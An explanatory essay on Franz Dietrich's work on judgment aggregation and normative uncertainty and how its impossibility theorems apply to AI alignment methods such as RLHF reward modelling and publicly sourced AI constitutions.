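# Franz Dietrich's work on aggregation and normative uncertainty, and its bearing on AI value alignment

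## Dietrich's research and the aggregation problems in AI alignment

Franz Dietrich is an economist and philosopher at the CNRS, France's national research organisation, and at the Paris School of Economics. He studies how a group can combine its members' views into one collective view, and how a single person should decide when unsure which values are right. Both problems come up in AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems act in accordance with human values. People disagree about values, so a developer who wants to train a model on human values has to combine conflicting views. Dietrich has written very little about AI, and other people have drawn nearly all the connections between his work and alignment.

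### Career and collaborations

Dietrich trained as a mathematician and took his doctorate at Oxford in 2003. His online profile lists posts in Konstanz, Maastricht, London and East Anglia, and dates his Paris affiliation from 2013. In 2010 he shared the Social Choice and Welfare Prize with his main co-author, Christian List, a philosopher now at LMU Munich. Social choice theory is the mathematical study of procedures, such as voting rules, for combining people's views.

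Dietrich and List ask whether a group's answers to several connected questions can be consistent whenever each member's answers are. Mongin (2018), in *Judgment Aggregation*, traces the question to legal scholarship, where Lewis Kornhauser and Lawrence Sager described how a panel of judges can reach one verdict by voting on the verdict itself and the opposite one by voting on the legal issues behind it. List and Philip Pettit turned this puzzle into a general theorem in 2002. Dietrich then built a framework that covers many logics. *Arrow-Type Impossibility for Genuinely Modal Judgments* (2026) recounts that he and List used it to show that, in a broad class of logics, aggregation that handles each question separately ends in dictatorship. That class includes the setting of Kenneth Arrow's 1951 theorem on combining preferences, the founding result of modern social choice theory.

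A more recent paper by the pair is about how groups revise their views when they learn something new. If every member of a committee hears that a road is closed and revises their opinions, the committee's new view should match its old view revised in light of the same news. According to the abstract on the Paris School of Economics' page *Franz Dietrich*, no aggregation procedure with standard properties guarantees this once the questions connect in non-trivial ways.

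Dietrich also works with Kai Spiekermann, a political philosopher at the London School of Economics, on when a majority is likely to get the facts right and whether discussion before a vote helps. Discussion usually helps, but they identify four exceptions, in all of which it makes the group count widely shared evidence too many times.

Dietrich and the economist and philosopher Philippe Mongin studied what happens when a group treats some questions as basic and the others as consequences of them. With Brian Jabarian, Dietrich studied how an individual should choose between options when uncertain about the standard of value itself.

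### Preferences, judgments, probabilities and values

An aggregation rule is a procedure that turns several people's inputs into one collective output. *Collective intelligence through aggregation* (Dietrich and List 2026) opens with a fairground example. Around 800 visitors guessed the weight of an ox, and the statistician Francis Galton took the median guess, 1,207 pounds. The ox weighed 1,198 pounds. The median is one aggregation rule, and the average is another. "Always believe the butcher" is also an aggregation rule, technically a dictatorship, because one person's input determines the output regardless of the others' inputs.

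The inputs to the rule can be preferences, judgments or probabilities. A preference is a ranking of options, as when three housemates each order the same films from best to worst. A judgment is an answer to a question, and answers can constrain each other. For example, anyone who accepts that the shop closes at six and that it is now seven must accept that it is shut. A probability is a degree of belief between 0 and 1. If one neighbour puts the chance of rain at 30% and another at 70%, an equal-weight average gives 50%.

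Normative uncertainty is uncertainty about which standard of value is correct, rather than about facts. Dietrich and Jabarian illustrate the difference with a vaccination policy in *Decision under Normative Uncertainty*. A health authority may know for certain that compulsory vaccination would raise welfare but still not know whether the gain justifies overriding people who refuse, and more data would not settle that question. Steingrüber and Baum (2025) point out in *Justifications for Democratizing AI Alignment and Their Prospects* that normative uncertainty is broader than moral uncertainty, because an AI system must also respect non-moral norms.

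These inputs are less distinct than their definitions suggest. Someone who prefers A to B to C holds, in effect, the judgments "A is better than B", "B is better than C" and "A is better than C". Because preferences can be translated into judgments in this way, Arrow's theorem about preferences follows as a corollary of a theorem about judgments.

### How to read an impossibility theorem

Much of Dietrich's work consists of impossibility theorems, which prove that no aggregation rule meets every condition on a given list. Any rule must therefore violate at least one condition, but this does not mean that groups cannot decide sensibly. The practical question is what a group loses by dropping each condition.

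*Supervaluationism about vagueness and indeterminacy* (List, Egré and Dietrich 2026) is mainly about vague language, but it treats rival moral theories as another case of perspectives that need combining. It gives an example in which three moral theories are used to assess a policy. The policy is both fair and kind according to the first theory, fair but unkind according to the second, and kind but unfair according to the third. By majority, the policy is fair and it is also kind. But according to two of the three theories it is not both, so the collective view contradicts itself.

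The conditions at stake are these:

- the rule accepts any combination of consistent views;
- its output is consistent and leaves no question open;
- if all perspectives agree on everything, the output follows them;
- the collective answer on a question depends only on the answers to that question (independence);
- every perspective can make a difference at least sometimes.

List and colleagues show that no rule satisfies all five when the questions include the negations and combinations of one another.

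Giving up the last condition leaves only dictatorships, in which one moral theory decides everything. Giving up the third gains nothing, since the impossibility survives without it. Giving up independence is more promising. The group could vote on "fair" and on "kind" and deduce whether the policy is both. In this example the result is that it is both, although two of the three theories reject that conclusion. Another option is to let the output leave questions open. A rule that accepts only what all the theories accept never produces a contradiction, but here it gives no answer to any of the three questions. The last option is to restrict the inputs. If the theories can be ordered along a single axis so that, on every question, all those in favour are on one side of all those against, majority voting is consistent again (ties aside). List and colleagues call this a very demanding assumption.

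Which condition is easiest to give up depends on the task. A court has to return a verdict, whereas an advisory panel can often leave the question open. Dietrich and List similarly think that four of the six conditions in their 2026 theorem are hard to drop and that the other two, including independence, are more contestable.

### Three ways in which human values reach a model

The most familiar alignment method is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback* (Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues, 2024) describes the basic version. A language model produces several responses to a prompt, and people pick the better of two. The developer then fits a reward model, a function that gives each response a score, to predict these choices. Reinforcement learning then adjusts the language model towards responses that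 score highly.

The aggregation takes place in the fitting step, where it is easy to miss. In the usual formula, the probability that a person picks response A over response B is

$$\frac{1}{1+e^{-(r(A)-r(B))}}$$

where $r$ is the score. Say 60 of 100 people prefer a blunt answer and 40 a tactful one. The best-fitting gap between the two scores is then ln(0.6/0.4), about 0.41 in favour of bluntness. But a hundred people who all preferred bluntness and clicked the wrong button 40% of the time would produce exactly the same gap. RLHF methods assume a single true reward that everybody's choices reflect, give or take some noise, so the fitted scores do not distinguish a minority from a mistake. Conitzer and colleagues conclude that training on diverse sources amounts to an implicit and rather flawed form of preference aggregation. The developer has used an aggregation rule without choosing one.

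With a constitution, the human input is a written list of principles, and a model does most of the comparing that people do in RLHF. In the method that Bai and colleagues introduced in 2022, a model drafts an answer and then revises it several times, each time to fit a principle drawn from the list. The final version becomes training data. In a second stage, a separate feedback model receives a prompt, two candidate answers and some of the principles. The probability it assigns to each answer is used to train a reward model.

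Bai and colleagues wrote their own principles in a way they described as fairly ad hoc. A constitution with public input adds a first step, in which people propose or vote on principles and somebody turns the votes into one list. Conitzer and colleagues describe this as aggregating preferences into a representative constitution. Judgment aggregation seems a closer match, because principles are statements that people accept or reject, and accepting some of them restricts which others one can consistently accept. A majority may support each principle on the final list even though no voter would accept the whole list, and the list may contradict itself.

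The third way, so far mainly a research proposal, starts from moral theories instead of from a crowd. The designer lists the theories that seem possible, assigns each a credence (a degree of belief that it is correct), works out how each theory values the available options, and combines the results. *Accounting for Context* (2026), on shaping moral credences for value alignment, is a recent example. Baum and Slavkovik (2025), in *Aggregation Problems in Machine Ethics and AI Alignment*, give a general formula for the last step, which multiplies the value a theory assigns to an option by the credence in that theory and sums over all theories. It also sums over possible factual contexts, so it covers ignorance about the world.

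Their running example is a platform that must decide whether to remove a post containing "Napalm Girl", the Vietnam War photograph of a naked, burned child. Suppose the designer has credence 0.7 in a theory that emphasizes historical memory and assigns a value of 2 to keeping the post and 1 to removing it. The designer has credence 0.3 in a theory that emphasizes the child's dignity and assigns −4 to keeping the post and 1 to removing it. Keeping the post then scores 0.7 × 2 + 0.3 × (−4) = 0.2, and removing it scores 1. The platform therefore removes the post, although the theory the designer finds more plausible favors keeping it. This result depends on the −4, which is meaningful only if both theories measure value on a common scale.

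In this calculation the "voters" are theories and the inputs are numerical values weighted by credence, so it is closest to Dietrich's work with Jabarian. If several people supplied conflicting credences, the designer would first have to combine them, a separate problem that Dietrich and List have also studied.

### What Dietrich has said about AI, and who cites him

Dietrich's contact with AI research goes back at least to May 2014, when he took part in a seminar on judgment aggregation at Dagstuhl, a German centre for computer science. The seminar report lists artificial intelligence among its keywords. In its executive summary, Dietrich, Endriss and colleagues (2014) regretted that researchers from different disciplines worked on judgment aggregation with almost no joint projects. One of Dietrich's four co-authors was Marija Slavkovik, who wrote with Baum eleven years later. The seminar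 came before RLHF for language models and addressed how to combine judgments, whatever their source.

Dietrich's clearest remark on AI is one sentence in the introduction to his 2026 paper with List. They mention that aggregation problems also arise in artificial intelligence, for instance when merging several databases or combining the inputs of several AI agents. List repeated the point in *How groups make good decisions*, an LMU Munich news item about the paper. Both examples concern machines pooling information rather than whose values a model should follow.

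Dietrich's work contains little else about AI. The publications listed on Panthéon-Sorbonne's page *M. Franz Dietrich* run from 2011 to 2026, and none has a title about AI. The page omits the 2026 paper with List and their book *Judgment Aggregation*, so he may still have mentioned AI somewhere. The paper with List and Egré discusses rival moral theories but not AI. List has written about AI and moral uncertainty without Dietrich. His homepage, *Christian List*, includes articles on group agency and AI (2021) and on whether AI systems can have free will (2025), and a 2025 working paper with Z. Goldschmidt on resolving moral uncertainty.

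Alignment papers cite Dietrich's work but make little use of it. Conitzer and colleagues argue that developers should use social choice theory to decide whose feedback to collect and how to combine it. They cite a 2016 survey by Dietrich and List once, as the reference for subjective probabilities in a list of the kinds of input that social choice theorists have learned to aggregate. They do not apply any of the survey's results to RLHF.

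Baum and Slavkovik engage more closely with Dietrich's work. They cite Dietrich and Jabarian first for the observation that people often model moral decisions with numerical values and not just rankings, and again in a footnote to their credence-weighted formula, where they refer readers to Dietrich and Jabarian for a full taxonomy of such methods, under the name Expectationalism. The formula therefore has the same basic form as the theories Dietrich and Jabarian study, but Baum and Slavkovik use it to classify the places where aggregation enters a machine's moral reasoning and do not discuss how those theories differ. Their own thesis, against Conitzer and colleagues, is that polling people does not spare a designer the hard moral questions, because choosing who takes part and which rule combines their answers is already a moral decision.

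## Combining judgments on linked questions, and what this means for AI constitutions

People who help to write a constitution for an AI model give answers that depend on each other. Whether the model should refuse a request, for example, depends on how dangerous the information is and on what a model ought to do with dangerous information. Here is a constructed example with three voters and three statements:

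- p: this information is dangerous;
- r: a model should refuse to give out dangerous information;
- q: the model should refuse this request.

All three voters agree that q holds exactly when p and r both hold. They vote as follows.

| | p | r | q |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voter 1 | yes | yes | yes |
| Voter 2 | yes | no | no |
| Voter 3 | no | yes | no |
| Majority | yes | yes | no |

Each voter's answers are consistent, but the majority's answers contradict each other. The majority holds that the information is dangerous and that a model should refuse to provide dangerous information, but also that the model should not refuse.

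### Six conditions that no rule can meet

It would be natural to blame majority voting and look for a better rule. Dietrich and List prove in their 2026 paper that the search fails if one asks for six conditions together. Three of them also appear in the theorem about rival moral theories: universality (the rule accepts any combination of consistent answers), collective rationality (the group's answers are complete and consistent) and independence (each question is decided on its own). The other three are:

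- **Anonymity:** it makes no difference who gave which answers.
- **Pairwise neutrality:** suppose the group splits into two camps, and everyone in a camp submits the same set of answers. A camp that gets its way with one set would also get its way if the camps swapped sets.

- **Reinforcement monotonicity:** if somebody switches to exactly the group's set of answers, the group's answers stay the same.

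According to Theorem 1, no aggregation rule meets all six conditions when the problem is "non-simple". A problem is non-simple if it allows three or more answers that are jointly inconsistent but become consistent when any one is removed. The example is non-simple because "yes to p, yes to r, no to q" is inconsistent, while any two of those answers are compatible.

For three voters and these three statements, the proof is short. The conditions imply that the group adopts any unanimous answer. Suppose one voter answers yes-no-no and the other two answer no-no-no, so that they disagree only about p. If the lone voter won, anonymity and neutrality would let any lone voter win whenever one side answers yes-no-no and the other no-no-no. Suppose one of the pair then switches to yes-no-no. The remaining no-no-no voter is now alone and should win, but reinforcement monotonicity requires the group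 to stay with yes-no-no. So the pair must win, and by independence the majority always decides p. The same argument applies to r. When everyone accepts p, q must get the same answer as r, so the majority decides q too. The conditions therefore imply majority voting, which produced the contradiction in the table.

The theorem also covers numerical questions. In Dietrich and List's example, three experts estimate a country's output per worker, its number of workers and its GDP, which is the product of the other two. The median estimates are €106,000, 26 million and €2,900 billion, but the product of the first two is €2,756 billion. Averaging the estimates also produces a mismatch.

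### How voters can exploit the links

Dietrich and List show that independence protects a group against strategic voting. They also accept that it is fair to ask why the group's view on refusal should ignore what its members think about danger. This question makes independence look like the condition to drop.

They call a rule manipulable if someone who disagrees with the group's answer to a question can move that answer towards their own by misreporting their view on that question or another. Averaging is manipulable even with a single question, since anyone who finds the average too low can raise it by exaggerating upwards. The median is not, because someone who is already above it leaves it unchanged by going higher.

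According to Theorem 2, any rule that satisfies universality and is never manipulable also satisfies independence and reinforcement monotonicity. Theorem 3 follows immediately and states that, in a non-simple problem, every rule that satisfies universality, collective rationality, anonymity and pairwise neutrality is manipulable in some cases.

Such an opportunity arises in the example if the group uses a premise-based rule, which puts p and r to a majority vote and deduces q. If everyone votes honestly, both pass and the model refuses. Voter 2 thinks the information is dangerous but does not want the model to refuse. If voter 2 falsely answers no to p, then p fails by two votes to one and the model does not refuse. But the group then judges the information harmless, which voter 2 does not believe. Voter 3 could also block the refusal by misreporting r.

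Whether people would actually do this depends on what they care about. In an earlier paper, *Strategy-Proof Judgment Aggregation* (2007), Dietrich and List separate the opportunity to manipulate from the incentive. Their example has the same voting pattern, with a university committee deciding whether a candidate is good at teaching, good at research and therefore deserving of tenure. Under the premise-based rule, a member who cares only about the tenure decision has an incentive to misreport, but one who cares only about getting the reasons right does not. If everyone cares only about the outcome, voters have safe strategies that lead to the same conclusion as a direct vote on tenure.

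Public input on AI probably attracts both kinds of people. An outcome-oriented person, for example, might want models to answer questions about drugs and not care what the constitution says about danger.

The 2007 paper also contains a harsher impossibility theorem for yes/no questions. If the questions are connected closely enough, as they are in the tenure case, the only non-manipulable rules that always give complete and consistent answers are dictatorships, provided that the outcome on each question can be either yes or no. The 2026 version extends the problem to questions with more than two possible answers and requires only weaker connections, but it assumes from the start that the rule treats voters equally.

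### The ways out and what they cost

A premise-based rule always produces consistent answers, but somebody has to choose the premises, and in the example that choice determines the result. With p and r as premises, the model refuses. With p and q as premises, the group accepts that the information is dangerous, rejects refusal, and has to conclude that models need not refuse dangerous information. With r and q as premises, it has to conclude that the information is not dangerous. Each result overrides a different two-to-one majority. Dietrich and List think the choice is harmless when some questions are clearly more basic than others, but they doubt that there is a clear criterion for this in complex systems such as the economy. Which questions are more basic is at least as debatable in ethics, where many people revise a principle when they see what it implies in a particular case.

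In *The Premiss-Based Approach to Judgment Aggregation*, Dietrich and Mongin (2010) let any set of statements serve as premises and ask when the premise-based rule respects unanimous views on the remaining statements. It doesn't always do so. If p, r and q are all premises, and the group deduces its view on the linking statement "q holds exactly when p and r do", it can accept p and r, reject q, and conclude that the link is false even though every voter accepts it.

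More natural premises can also go wrong. Suppose refusal requires that the information is dangerous, that it is hard to find elsewhere, and that models should refuse to provide information of that kind. Three voters each reject a different one of these conditions, so all three oppose refusal. Yet each condition passes by two votes to one, so the model refuses. Dietrich and Mongin prove that changing the voting rule doesn't solve this problem if the premises are connected closely enough, either directly or through other statements. In that case, any rule that decides each premise separately, never overrides a unanimous group, and always gives complete, consistent answers makes one person dictator over the premises.

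Distance-based rules select the consistent set of answers that is closest, in total, to what everyone submitted, so nobody has to choose premises. If distance is the number of differing answers, then yes-yes-yes is 0 from voter 1 and 2 from each of the others, a total of 4. Yes-no-no and no-yes-no also total 4, while no-no-no totals 5. The three tied sets are the same three that the different choices of premises produced, and a tie-break would have to settle whether the model refuses. Counting disagreement about q double would rule out refusal, because yes-yes-yes would then total 6 and the other two 5, but somebody would have to justify that weight. The rule also violates independence, so by Theorem 2 it is open to manipulation.

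Another option is to keep the median but restrict the inputs to "comonotonic" profiles, in which, for any two people, one person's answers are at least as high as the other's on every question. Counting yes as higher than no, voters 2 and 3 violate this, since voter 2 is higher on p and voter 3 is higher on r. If voter 3 had answered no-no-no, the three sets of answers would line up from high to low, with voter 2's in the middle on every question. The median would then be voter 2's set, which is consistent. However, a developer cannot make the public disagree in this pattern. Discussion might bring people closer to a shared way of seeing the problem, a hypothesis from the literature on deliberative democracy that Dietrich and List mention in 2007, but it may not do so in practice.

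Finally, a group can give up answering every question. Voting on q alone is non-manipulable and leaves the reasons open. A high enough threshold works as well. The 2007 paper states that if $n$ people vote, and $z$ is the size of the largest set of answers that contradict each other only jointly, acceptance must require at least $m$ votes, where

$$m > n - \frac{n}{z}.$$

With $z = 3$, that means more than two thirds. Among three voters, this requires unanimity, and the voters in the example are not unanimous on any question.

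### A constitution written from public votes

Alignment researchers have already connected constitutions with judgment aggregation. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) describes constitutional training as a move from aggregating preferences to aggregating judgments about principles, and cites List and Pettit's 2002 theorem. Dietrich and List's 2026 paper does not make that connection.

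The obvious case to examine is Collective Constitutional AI, which Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit, ran in 2023. Huang, Liao and colleagues (2024) describe it in *Collective Constitutional AI*. They recruited 1,002 US adults, roughly representative by age, gender, income and region, and used Polis, an online platform where people vote "agree", "disagree" or "pass" on short statements. After voting on 30 statements, participants could add their own. They contributed 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes. Moderators removed duplicates, nonsense, offensive entries and demands that training could not meet, such as that the AI report illegal activity, which left 275 statements.

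The software sorted participants into two opinion groups by their voting patterns. The researchers then scored each statement by "group-aware consensus", which is meant to protect minorities from the majority. It multiplies the estimated probability of agreement in one group by that in the other. If 90% of one group and 50% of the other agree, the score is 0.45, however large the first group is.

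The researchers took the highest-scoring statements until they had 95 distinct ideas, the number in Anthropic's existing constitution, which put the cutoff score at 0.723. They then merged similar statements and reworded them as instructions, producing a constitution of 75 principles, according to Anthropic (2023). A model trained on it showed less social bias across nine categories than one trained on the company's constitution, and did about equally well on language and maths tests.

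This procedure does not satisfy independence. A person's votes on other statements help determine their opinion group, and whether a statement makes the top 95 depends on how other statements scored. But these violations don't help make the accepted statements consistent, because the software never checks whether they fit with one another.

The high cutoff gives some protection against contradictions. A product of two probabilities cannot exceed either of them, so every accepted statement had estimated agreement of at least 72.3% in both groups. For any three accepted statements, at most 3 × 27.7% = 83.1% of people do not agree with all three, so at least 16.9% do. If those people are consistent, the three statements cannot contradict each other. This guarantee does not extend to four statements, since 4 × 27.7% is more than 100%. The calculation also treats the estimates as if everyone had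 voted on every statement, but the average participant saw only a small part of the list.

### Who settles the conflicts

Strictly speaking, Theorem 1 does not rule out anything Huang and colleagues did, because it applies when a group must give a complete and consistent set of answers to linked questions. Here people voted on each statement separately, and nobody required consistency. A statement that missed the cutoff was dropped, but the group did not thereby endorse its opposite.

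Flat contradictions were also unlikely to be the main problem. The public constitution's first principle favours the "least dangerous or hateful" response, and its second favours honesty and closeness to the truth. Almost anyone can accept both, because they conflict only when somebody asks for information that is both true and dangerous. The researchers found high agreement on each principle, but this is little evidence that people would agree on how to answer such a request.

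The model still has to answer the request or refuse it. In the constructed example, a public vote of this kind covers r, the general principle. The model judges for itself whether the information is dangerous and deduces whether to refuse. Voters 2 and 3 would both object to a refusal, but nobody asks them. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that they included principles independently of each other, "leaving the question of trade-offs up to the model", and that such trade-offs would need much more human input. *Rules, Cases, and Reasoning* (2024) makes a similar complaint about how the model interprets the principles. The public exercise moves the aggregation to a later stage without removing it. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026) reach much the same view in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, noting that a constitution is itself a product of aggregation and that somebody must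 still use discretion when its principles conflict.

At that later stage, the principles themselves act as voters. Each principle favours one of two responses, and some method has to turn these votes into a decision. *Open Problems in Constitutional Preference Reconstruction* (2026) proposes holding the principles fixed and comparing several methods: a language model that reads the whole constitution, a majority vote of the principles, a priority vote in which the most accurate applicable principle wins, and decision trees trained on the votes. The more these methods disagree, the more the decision depends on the method rather than the written text. A priority order would keep the model's choices orderly, but it would give the top principle something like dictatorial power, and the public in 2023 never voted on an order.

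There is evidence that this discretion matters in practice. *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models* (2025) started from 3,307 values that Claude models express in ordinary use and generated over 300,000 scenarios that force a trade-off between two of them. The test exposed contradictions and ambiguities in model specifications, the documents in which developers set out intended behaviour. *Mind the Gap* (2026), summarizing the results, notes that models prioritized values differently in ambiguous cases. Strong disagreement between models was a good predictor of a problem in the specification. A list of separately approved principles is no better protected against contradictions and ambiguities than these specifications, although the specifications did not come from public votes.

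### Public input since 2025

OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) instead started with people's judgments of specific responses. About 1,000 people in 19 countries ranked four possible responses to each of several prompts and gave their reasons. They didn't have to read the Model Spec, OpenAI's document on how models should behave. A reasoning model ranked the same responses by applying the Spec, and participants agreed with it about 80% of the time. Disagreements clustered around political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories. Researchers and automated systems then turned the disagreements into proposed changes to the Spec, and OpenAI decided internally which to adopt.

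This resembles a vote on q without a vote on p or r. It avoids an inconsistent ballot but does not settle the rule behind the verdicts. In the constructed example, two out of three voters oppose refusal. A researcher could explain that verdict only by inferring that the information is not dangerous or that dangerous information need not be refused, and a majority rejects each explanation. Participants' written reasons would help to show the split, but the researcher could not use them to determine which majority to override. OpenAI did not check its final proposals with participants, and it acknowledges that they judged behaviour in isolation, without weighing trade-offs between principles.

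*Rules, Cases, and Reasoning* recommends adding concrete cases to public deliberation about principles. This would make the constitution more specific, but if people voted on both cases and principles, p, r and q could all be on the same ballot. If the results then had to be complete and consistent, Theorem 1 would apply again. That seems an acceptable drawback, since the people who have to resolve a contradiction on the ballot can at least see it.

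Voters could also choose between whole constitutions. In *Beyond Preferences* (2026), 51 people compared constitutions generated by two algorithms and said which they preferred, both personally and for governing AI in the United States. They also rated each document for coherence, among other qualities. Because voters answer a single question when they choose between complete documents, the vote cannot create a contradiction that neither document contained. However, this gives more power to whoever, or whatever algorithm, writes the options. Another 50 people judged individual principles, which is useful feedback, but the approved principles must then be made to fit together.

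Anthropic has since kept control of the drafting. *Claude's new constitution* (2026) announced a long document that explains the company's intentions and reasons. People inside and outside the company contributed, as did several Claude models, but *Claude’s Constitution* presents the text as the company's own vision and the final authority on it. Anthropic also surveys the public on a much larger scale than in 2023. Nearly 52,000 Americans answered the survey that Anthropic (2026) published in June, but the published results concern their hopes and fears about AI, such as curing diseases and losing jobs. These results are not votes on principles, so they provide no set of collective judgments to which the theorem could apply.

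The most direct response to the problem of conflicting principles is *Living constitutions* (Beltoft, Vistrup and colleagues, November 2026), a proposal for national AI models that uses Denmark as its running example. It would give each provision one of three labels. "Settled" means deliberation produced agreement. "Contested" means a lasting disagreement remains, and the constitution then prints the minority's wording beside the main one, with equal standing. "Underdetermined" means the drafters have deliberately left the matter for later, for example because the answer depends on which country's law applies.

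In the theorem's terms, this openly gives up completeness. The label "contested" applies only if the disagreement survives informed discussion, belongs to a recognizable part of the public, and concerns values rather than facts that evidence could settle. In the constructed example, the dispute about r might qualify, but the dispute about p probably would not, because it depends on how dangerous the information is, which someone would have to find out.

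Beltoft and colleagues leave the model's behaviour under a contested provision to training and deployment. The model might present several views, follow the main wording by default, or hand the decision to a person. The developer or deployer still has to choose, but at least it can see that there is a choice to make, and the losing side's position is on record. The proposal has not yet been tested with a real public. In simulations, the process stayed robust when half of the citizens acted in bad faith, as long as three quarters of the deliberating body acted in good faith. Voter 2 poses a different threat, that of an otherwise sincere participant who misreports one answer to change another.

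## Combining preferences, and what this means for training on human feedback

In training on human feedback, people see two responses and pick the better one, which is simpler than voting on principles. But these answers are linked too, because anyone who ranks A above B and B above C must also rank A above C. A majority can break this rule even when every voter obeys it. Arrow's theorem extends the problem from majority voting to aggregation rules in general.

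### Arrow's theorem as a theorem about judgments

Suppose several people each rank three or more options. Arrow looked for a rule that turns their rankings into a group ranking and meets four conditions:

- it accepts any combination of rankings;
- its output is a complete ranking without cycles;
- if everyone ranks A above B, so does the group (unanimity);
- the group's ranking of A and B depends only on how people rank A and B (independence).

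He proved that only dictatorships meet all four.

Dietrich and List (2007) derive this result in *Arrow's theorem in judgment aggregation* by translating rankings into judgments of the form "x is better than y". Their proof covers many kinds of linked questions, but for rankings it reduces to two steps.

A set of people is "winning" on a proposition if the group accepts the proposition whenever exactly those people do. Suppose the set C is winning on "x is better than y". If everyone in C ranks the options x, y, z from best to worst, and everyone else ranks them y, z, x, then the group puts x above y because C is winning on that proposition, and y above z because everybody does. It must therefore put x above z, although only the people in C do. So C is also winning on "x is better than z", and similar steps show the same for every other pair.

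Suppose C and D are two winning sets. People in both rank the options x, y, z. Those only in C rank them z, x, y, those only in D rank them y, z, x, and everyone else ranks them z, y, x. Exactly the members of C put x above y, and exactly the members of D put y above z, so the group accepts both propositions. It must then put x above z, which only the people in both sets do. The overlap of two winning sets is therefore winning, and so is the overlap of all of them. By unanimity, this overlap contains at least one person. That person belongs to every winning set, so everyone else together cannot form one. On any pair, either the supporters or the opponents win, so this person is a winning set alone and therefore a dictator.

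### An election with three winners

Conitzer and colleagues conclude that a group that wants to avoid dictators and vetoes must weaken independence. Many rules do so, and they can disagree, as in this example with 23 voters:

| Voters | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | A | B | C |
| 4 | A | C | B |
| 9 | B | C | A |
| 4 | C | A | B |
| 2 | C | B | A |

The Borda rule gives an option two points for each first place and one for each second place. C wins with 25 points, ahead of B with 24 and A with 20. Instant runoff eliminates C, which has the fewest first places, and A then beats B by 12 votes to 11. Majorities prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, so the head-to-head votes form a cycle. A third rule, ranked pairs, drops the narrowest of these majorities, A over B, so B wins.

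If A drops out, B beats C by 13 votes to 10 under the Borda rule too. Nobody has changed their mind about B and C, but the group's ranking of them has flipped, which violates independence. The violation also lets voters gain by misreporting their preferences. If two of the nine people who rank the options B, C, A falsely put C last, C falls to 23 points and their favourite, B, wins with 24.

Conitzer and colleagues want developers to choose the rule for combining preferences openly. In one proposal, a jury ranks the responses to each prompt, a stated rule merges the rankings, and the developer trains the reward model on the result. In another, a model learns to predict how people with given characteristics would rate a response, and the developer combines predicted ratings for a representative sample of the population. Their most radical proposal skips fine-tuning. For every prompt, the system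 generates many candidate responses, simulates a vote on them and returns the winner.

They also suggest that people could elect representatives to give feedback, or choose whether to rank responses, rate them or comment in their own words. They leave open whether every evaluator should count equally, since some may have more relevant experience.

### Why a reward model ranks responses by Borda score

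Standard RLHF already uses a rule close to Borda's. The Bradley–Terry model is the usual formula for turning score gaps into choice probabilities. Halpern and colleagues consider an idealized case with unlimited comparisons and a reward model that can give each response any score.

If a response wins more comparisons than the model predicts, raising its score improves the fit. If it wins fewer, lowering the score does. At the best fit, the model's predictions are therefore right on average for every response $y$:

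$$\operatorname{average}_{z}\left[\frac{1}{1+e^{-(r(y)-r(z))}}\right]=\operatorname{average}_{z}\left[P(y \text{ beats } z)\right]$$

Here $r$ is the score, and $z$ ranges over every response in the comparison set, including $y$ itself, which counts as a tie. The right-hand side is the Borda score of $y$ on a scale from 0 to 1. The left-hand side rises with $r(y)$, so a response with a higher Borda score must also have a higher $r$.

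For the 23 voters, the fitted rewards are about 0.12 for C, 0.06 for B and −0.17 for A. The model predicts that 51% of voters prefer C to B, but only 43% do.

The mathematics is much older than RLHF. Ernst Zermelo published the central equation in a 1929 paper on scoring tournaments. *Distributional Preference Learning* (2023) restated the result for annotators who differ in ways that the reward model's inputs don't record.

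In Arrow's terms, idealized RLHF avoids dictatorship by giving up independence. Some developers instead replace the split on each pair with the majority's choice before fitting the model. Halpern and colleagues show that this produces the Copeland rule, which counts how many head-to-head contests a response wins. In the example, A, B and C win one each, so all three would get the same reward.

### What giving up independence costs

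Language models produce many near-copies of the same answer. Suppose we add a paraphrase of B to the example, everyone ranks it right next to B, and 12 of the 23 voters slightly prefer the original. If an option gets one point each time a voter ranks it above another option, B now scores 11 + 13 + 12 = 36 and C scores 15 + 10 + 10 = 35. B overtakes C because it appears twice. If the paraphrase had been of A, C would have extended its lead over B to 40 against 35. The result therefore depends on which responses the model happened to generate.

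Halpern and colleagues describe a remedy that gives each response less weight the more other responses resemble it, so a group of near-copies counts roughly as one response. This makes the scores stable, but someone has to define how similar two responses are. A measure based on wording might treat two phrasings of the same advice as different, and a recommendation and its negation as similar.

The Borda rule also favours responses that few people rank low over responses with strong but narrower support. That may suit a question about bereavement, where a safe answer is good enough for most people, but critics complain that the rule rewards blandness.

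Later training can magnify small differences in reward. In the idealized case, reinforcement learning multiplies the original probability of each response by $e^{\beta r}$, then rescales the results to sum to 1. A higher $\beta$ lets the model move further from its starting point. At $\beta = 50$, the small gap in reward between C and B multiplies the ratio of C's probability to B's by about 18.

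### Further losses in practice

A real reward model cannot score each response separately, because it has to generalize to responses that nobody has compared. As a crude example, suppose it scored responses only by length. People generally prefer the longer response, but everyone prefers one 500-word answer to a rambling 510-word version. The model learns to score longer responses higher, so it gives the rambling version the higher score and violates unanimity as well as independence.

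Actual reward models use much richer features, but Halpern and colleagues report a proof that unanimity can fail whenever the reward is a weighted sum of fixed features, and later work extends this to more flexible models. A model has to fit all comparisons with the same parameters, so it can get a unanimous comparison wrong if fitting the others improves the overall fit more.

Developers also see only a sample of people and questions. Qiu (2024), in *Representative Social Choice*, finds that when every question has two possible answers, majority voting on a large enough sample comes close to the best result for the whole population. The sample has to grow with the complexity of the model. With three or more possible answers per question, Qiu proves impossibility theorems like Arrow's, using probabilistic versions of unanimity and independence and a condition on convergence. More data reduces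 sampling error but does not remove the conflict between these conditions.

Comparisons also don't record how strongly people prefer one answer to another. Suppose 60 people rate a blunt answer 0.6 and a tactful one 0.5, while 40 people rate the blunt one 0 and the tactful one 1. If everyone picks the answer they rate higher, the blunt answer wins 60 to 40. But its average rating is only 0.36, compared with 0.70 for the tactful one.

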